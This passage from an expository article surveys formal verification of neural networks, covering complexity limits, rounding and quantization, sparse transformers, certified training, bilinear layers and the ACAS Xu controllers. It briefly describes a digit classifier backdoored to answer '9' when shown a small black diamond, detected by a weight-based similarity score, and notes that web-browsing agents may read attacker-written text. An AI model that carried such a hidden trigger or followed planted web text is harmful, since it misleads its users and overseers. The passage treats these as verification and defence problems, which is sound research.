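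Small gaps can also compound across layers. If features account for 99% of the signal that passes through each of 50 layers, and these shares multiply, then features account for 0.99^50, or 61%, of the signal that passes through all of them. At 95% per layer, the share is 8%. This picture is simplified, since signals can skip layers through the residual stream, but it shows how most of a long computation can remain unexplained even when features account for nearly all of the signal at each layer.

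Readable features are also weak evidence that the explained part is right. Ladner and Althoff cite a 2026 finding that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those trained on real models. They also cite a finding from the same year that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. A wrong feature cannot make a proof false, but choosing features for readability gives no reason to expect a tight bound.

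### Complexity results

A verifier that always gave a quick answer for ReLU networks could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it can rule out intermediate values. Asking whether some input makes all these quantities zero is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

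Ladner and colleagues describe 100 competition questions that use an encoding of this type to test whether verifiers give correct answers. The network has only one hidden layer, with 700 neurons for 100 variables and 500 conditions, so verification is NP-hard even for shallow networks. In a related result about explaining decisions, Barceló and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that it is NP-complete to determine whether changing at most a given number of input features can change an MLP's decision.

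Finding circuits is hard too. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied MLPs in which each neuron is a separate component. In these networks, it is NP-hard to find a circuit with at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. Some of their other problems are hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that appears to be larger than NP and contains questions of the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the circuit and the full network agree?"

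Adolfi and colleagues show that many of their problems are W[1]-hard, which means that there is probably no algorithm whose running time is exponential only in a quantity that stays small, such as the number of layers. Many of the problems stay hard even if one accepts a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest, or an algorithm that is right only with high probability.

They also found easier problems, including some that ask only for a quasi-minimal circuit, which Hadad and colleagues' binary search is guaranteed to find. A prover can use any circuit that shortens the proof, even if it is not the smallest and however the researcher found it.

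Some stronger hardness results assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT takes exponential time. They lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof is machine-checked and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, found by one of its Claude models, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP remains open. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables, for example, would contradict the hypothesis but still need about 10^30 steps for 10,000 variables.

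The W[1]-hardness theorems still hold, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a major reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems lack the algorithms described above. Its refutation removes that reason but does not show that such algorithms exist.

These results all concern worst cases, and training is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a difficult logic puzzle. Adolfi and colleagues argue that researchers' difficulty in finding faithful circuits suggests that real networks are hard cases too. Still, under their assumptions, the theorems rule out only a fast method that works for every network, and they do not show that any particular trained model is too hard to verify.

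### From the network to the running system

A proof that treats activations as exact real numbers must allow for rounding error. In single precision, one operation has a relative error of up to 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. In the worst case, adding 10,000 products multiplies this by about 10,000, to 0.0006 relative to the total size of the terms. The typical error is about a hundred times smaller because most of the rounding errors cancel. If the terms have a total size of 1 and the worst-case error triples in each layer, the error bound exceeds 1 after seven layers.

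Computers may also add the same numbers in a different order, depending on the hardware and on how many requests they are processing together. In single precision, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. A deployed model can therefore give different outputs for the same input, so a proof has to cover every order the system might use.

The 2026 competition faced this problem on a small scale. Its organisers checked each reported counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10^−4, they gave the tool full points but did not treat the counterexample as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on the software.

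Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, rounding can change a weight by up to 0.067. For a neuron with 10,000 inputs of size 1, rounding could change the weighted sum by up to 667, although the typical change is about 4. A proof about the original network would be very unlikely to still hold if it had to allow for a change of 667.

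It makes more sense to prove the claim about the quantized network directly. Verifiers can already handle very coarse weights, and the competition includes traffic-sign classifiers whose convolutional weights are all +1 or −1. With proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, a developer would only have to rerun the program on the quantized weights, because the general argument covers any weights. The new bound could be weaker.

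Language models also usually sample each token from probabilities computed from the logits. Every token has a probability above zero, so the claim that a model never outputs a certain token is false unless the system cuts off unlikely tokens. A proof could still bound the token's probability. If the forbidden token's logit is always at least 20.7 below the highest one, its probability at each step is at most e^−20.7, or about one in a billion. The chance that it appears in a million tokens is then at most about one in a thousand. Proving this requires establishing the margin for every context the model's own outputs could create, including very unlikely ones.

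Agents are even harder to verify because they read the output of tools and act over many steps. An agent that browses the web may read text written by an attacker, so the proof has to cover almost any text at every step. A guarantee on average performance is not enough. If an agent avoids failure with probability 99.9% at each step and failures are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a failure. Its actions also affect its later inputs, which can then fall outside the distribution that the guarantee assumed.

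A proof that covers any number of steps needs a set of safe states that the system never leaves. Engineers can prove that such a set exists for some small control systems. Ladner and colleagues describe nine control tasks in which a verifier uses a model of how the system moves to check such a set for every state in a bounded region. The tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A software agent's state includes files, accounts and the contents of websites. Nobody has a comparable model of how all of these change, and proving more about the agent's weights would not provide one.

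### What AI theorem provers change

AI systems can now write code, fill in the details of a proof and formalise it, which is much of the work that used to limit formal verification. Ladner and Althoff used AI to formalise the proofs of their own theorems in Lean. Gross and colleagues only sketched the argument behind their main sub-cubic proof, and completing that argument is a natural task for such a system.

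AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 questions to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers from it on the main track. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, though its developers think one of its solvers may be new. The result shows that AI can quickly match years of work by specialists, but Vibecheck did not extend verification to much larger networks.

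Users of an AI-written verifier have to trust its code unless the verifier provides a proof they can check. The competition does not yet require such proofs, which its organisers describe as a longer-term goal.

A better prover can find a proof sooner, but it cannot shorten a proof that is already as short as possible. Proof length matters even for the single-layer example. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second could run the cubic program's 10^22 operations in about four months. If every operation were a separate line in a formal proof, a checker that handled ten million lines per second would need about 32 million years to check it. In practice, someone would prove the program correct once, and users would have to trust the hardware that ran it.

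Some true claims about ReLU networks may have no short proof. One input is enough to show that a network breaks a rule, and anyone can check it by running the network, but no single input can show that the network always follows the rule. If every true rule had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, some networks behave well but no prover, however intelligent, can establish this in a reasonable number of steps.

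Nobody knows whether useful claims about trained models fall into this group. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors do not build up, but an AI prover may find patterns that people have missed. The 45 irregular networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S₅ and the 432-parameter network in ARC's *AlgZoo* would make good tests. Nobody has fully explained any of these networks, and all are small enough that researchers can compare a proposed bound with measured accuracy.

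## Choosing or training networks that can be verified

Many of these obstacles arise because the proof starts after training, with a network not designed for it. Developers can instead train networks to have small circuits, tight bounds or simple algebra. They can also choose a task small enough for existing verifiers.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In most transformers, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest entries in each weight matrix. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

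They then looked for circuits that perform 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

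One circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes (single neurons or channels) and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Sparse weights should also help with worst-case bounds. Suppose a neuron adds 2,048 inputs with weights of 1 or −1, and each input has an error of size 0.01. The total error could be as large as 20.48, though it would typically be about 0.45 if the errors had random signs. With only four inputs, the worst case is 0.04 and the typical error is 0.02. The worst case is about 45 times the typical error in the dense neuron but only twice the typical error in the sparse one. The weights that remain in a trained sparse model may be larger, however,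 and nobody appears to have measured how much sparsity tightens proven bounds in practice.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate between their activations. A proof about the dense model would then have to bound the errors of those maps.

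Small circuits can also be misleading. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, applied the pruning method to a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. Another test pruned a model using only prompts that contained a man's and a woman's name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, while the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. These results point to a flaw in the pruning method, not in sparse training. The replication set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits.

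Nobody appears to have directly proved a property of a circuit inside one of Gao and colleagues' models. Somani took two of their circuits, fitted a small ReLU network to each, and used a solver to compare these networks with short programs meant to explain them. The solver proved that the program for brackets matched its network on every input in a bounded set. It found a counterexample for the quotation mark program, which had matched every example used to select it. The solver examined the fitted networks, so the proof does not cover the sparse model itself.

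Somani also built a verifiable circuit for closing quotes in a densely trained model the size of GPT-2. This required removing layer normalisation and replacing an attention head's scoring with a short program that selects which token to read. The resulting circuit has three connections, and Somani proved that it chooses the right quotation mark for each of 1,280 listed prompts. The choice also stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to ε = 0.01. If u and v are the output weights for the right and wrong marks, this holds whenever

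score(right) − score(wrong) > ε · Σ |uₖ − vₖ|

because the right-hand side is the most that such a change can reduce the difference in scores. The full set of checks took 67 seconds. However, the circuit is not the model's only way of doing the task. Before Somani installed the program, removing the two attention heads first selected for the circuit still left the model correct on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

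### Certified training

Two networks can compute the same function but differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) both equal x for x in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1] for ReLU(x) and the looser range [−1, 2] for ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x). Certified training steers a network towards weights that give tight bounds.

For each training image, the method computes an interval bound on the network's outputs over all images within ε, and from this an upper bound on the loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a common version that minimises

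α · (upper bound on the worst loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on the worst image an attack finds)

The second term keeps the network accurate on actual images, since the interval bound alone can be far too pessimistic. Training with bounds tighter than intervals usually produces worse networks, apparently because the tighter bounds make the loss harder to optimise.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. It compares its networks with others of the same design that had only adversarial training, which trains on the altered images an attack finds and doesn't use bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right class for every input within ε of the image.

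| Images | ε | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, certified training | Certified accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

For the adversarially trained networks, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Certified training therefore makes proofs possible, but on CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by 9 to 20 percentage points. The loss compared with ordinary training is probably larger, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too.

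Published results may also be too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate images, the trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy was always worse. They also found that results for larger values of ε have improved little since the first interval-based methods.

Certified training tightens bounds only for the property in its loss, so someone has to write the specification before training starts. It does not produce an interpretation. However, *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of training methods, found that certified networks have sparser activations, which might make them easier to study. Ladner and Althoff used the same approach to retrain GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, showing that it can also make an interpretation easier to certify.

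### Layers with simpler algebra

A bilinear layer has no ReLUs, so a verifier does not have to split it into on and off cases. It multiplies two linear functions of its input:

output = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

where P, W and V are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies entries in the same position. Each output is a quadratic function xᵀQx, and anyone can compute the matrix Q from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, split Q into eigenvectors vᵢ, which are perpendicular directions in the input space, with eigenvalues λᵢ:

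xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This form can give much better bounds. For example, if the output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and both inputs are in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts each factor in [−2, 2] and the product in [−4, 4]. Multiplying out gives x₁² − x₂², which has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and interval arithmetic on this form gives the exact range, [−1, 1].

The eigenvalues also bound the error of a simplified explanation. If the explanation keeps only the largest terms, the omitted terms can change the output by at most |λ| · ‖x‖², where λ is the largest omitted eigenvalue in absolute value. In Pearce and colleagues' image classifiers, few eigenvalues were large, and keeping a handful for each class lowered test accuracy by about 0.01%. In language models, bilinear layers perform almost as well as the gated layers that many current models use.

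Stacking bilinear layers makes the algebra harder because each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so ten layers give degree 1,024. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similarity score for two deep networks of this kind, computed from their weights without writing out the polynomials. The score is 1 exactly when one network's output is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input. It also detected a backdoor that comparisons on clean images missed, which made a digit classifier answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. For transformers, the paper also replaces the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns.

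Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say this turns checking faithfulness into a solved algebraic problem. This is true for exact equality, but interpretations are usually approximate. A score just below 1 means that the difference is small on average over random Gaussian inputs, but it places no useful limit on the difference in the worst case.

*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) measures worst-case robustness by computing the distance from an input to the nearest point where two classes have equal scores. If this distance is greater than ε, no perturbation of size ε or less can change the prediction. Finding the nearest point means solving a system of polynomial equations, and the upper limit on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. So although a single bilinear layer is much easier to analyse, large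 networks remain difficult to verify.

### Small controllers

Researchers can verify some useful networks without changing how they are trained. The best-known examples are the 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

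In 2017 Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. They tested this property on 42 networks and proved it for all of them. Other properties were false for some networks, and some checks ran out of time. The networks are still a standard test for new methods. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports tighter bounds on them than the methods it was compared with, but leaves floating-point errors to future work.

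An interpretation would add little to these proofs, because the verifier already covers every input in the stated ranges. It could help engineers choose which rules to check, or help them repair a network that breaks one. For example, if engineers found from the weights that the other aircraft's speed barely affects a network's output in some situations, they could write a rule to test whether this is dangerous.

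The bigger gap is that the proof covers only a single decision by the network, and two aircraft can still collide after a series of individually reasonable decisions. Ruling this out requires a model of how the aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how quickly the aircraft respond. Interpreting the network would not supply any of these.

### Judging a proposed proof

Five questions help decide whether a proof is worth attempting. The cheapest come first.

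1. **Is there a formal specification?** Write the output condition as a formula and check that a useless program, such as one that always gives the same answer, would fail it.
2. **Can someone write down the input set?** Check that it contains the inputs that matter in use, not just tiny changes to a few examples.
3. **Is a plain verifier enough?** Try one, or run every input if there are few enough. If this settles the claim, nobody needs an interpretation to prove it.
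4. **Does the interpretation account for the whole computation?** Give every unexplained part its worst possible value. If the claim no longer holds, the proof needs a better explanation or a tighter bound on that part.
5. **How fast do the bounds loosen with depth?** Measure the growth over the first few layers and extrapolate. If an error starts at 0.001 and must stay below 1, it can triple in each of six layers or grow by 10% in each of 72.

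| | Small controller | Toy transformer (largest number) | One layer of GPT-2 | Frontier chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes, rules about advice | Yes, the largest number | Yes, a limit on the replacement network's error | Only for narrow properties |
| Input set | Ranges for five inputs | Every sequence of a fixed length | A box around recorded activations | All token sequences, but not just realistic conversations |
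| Plain verifier or brute force | Usually enough | Enough for four numbers, not for 20 | Gives a bound, often too large to be useful | Not feasible |
| Whole computation explained | Not needed | Yes, apart from a small remainder that the proof bounds | The proof bounds the error at this layer only | No |
| Loosening with depth | Manageable by splitting into cases | Already severe when a proof bounds four matrices separately | Becomes a problem when layers are chained | Too fast for current methods |

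For the controller, the best plan is to run a verifier and spend the remaining effort on the model of the aircraft. An interpretation helps most for the toy transformer. Brute force is impossible with 20 numbers, but Gross and colleagues' cubic proof still gives a useful bound.

A proof about one layer of GPT-2 is feasible and can show whether an autoencoder is accurate enough to rely on for inputs near a given sentence. It does not establish how the whole model behaves, and Ladner and Althoff's bounds are often too loose to show even whether the autoencoder is accurate enough. Retraining the autoencoder to tighten these bounds is a sensible first step.

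For a frontier chat model, a proof of general safety fails the first question because nobody can write the specification. A narrow claim, such as that the model never outputs a particular password, passes the first two questions but fails the other three. Developers can enforce that claim more easily with a short program outside the model that blocks any output containing the password. Existing tools can verify this program because it has a clear specification and a simple algorithm, but it would not stop the model from revealing the password in a disguised form.
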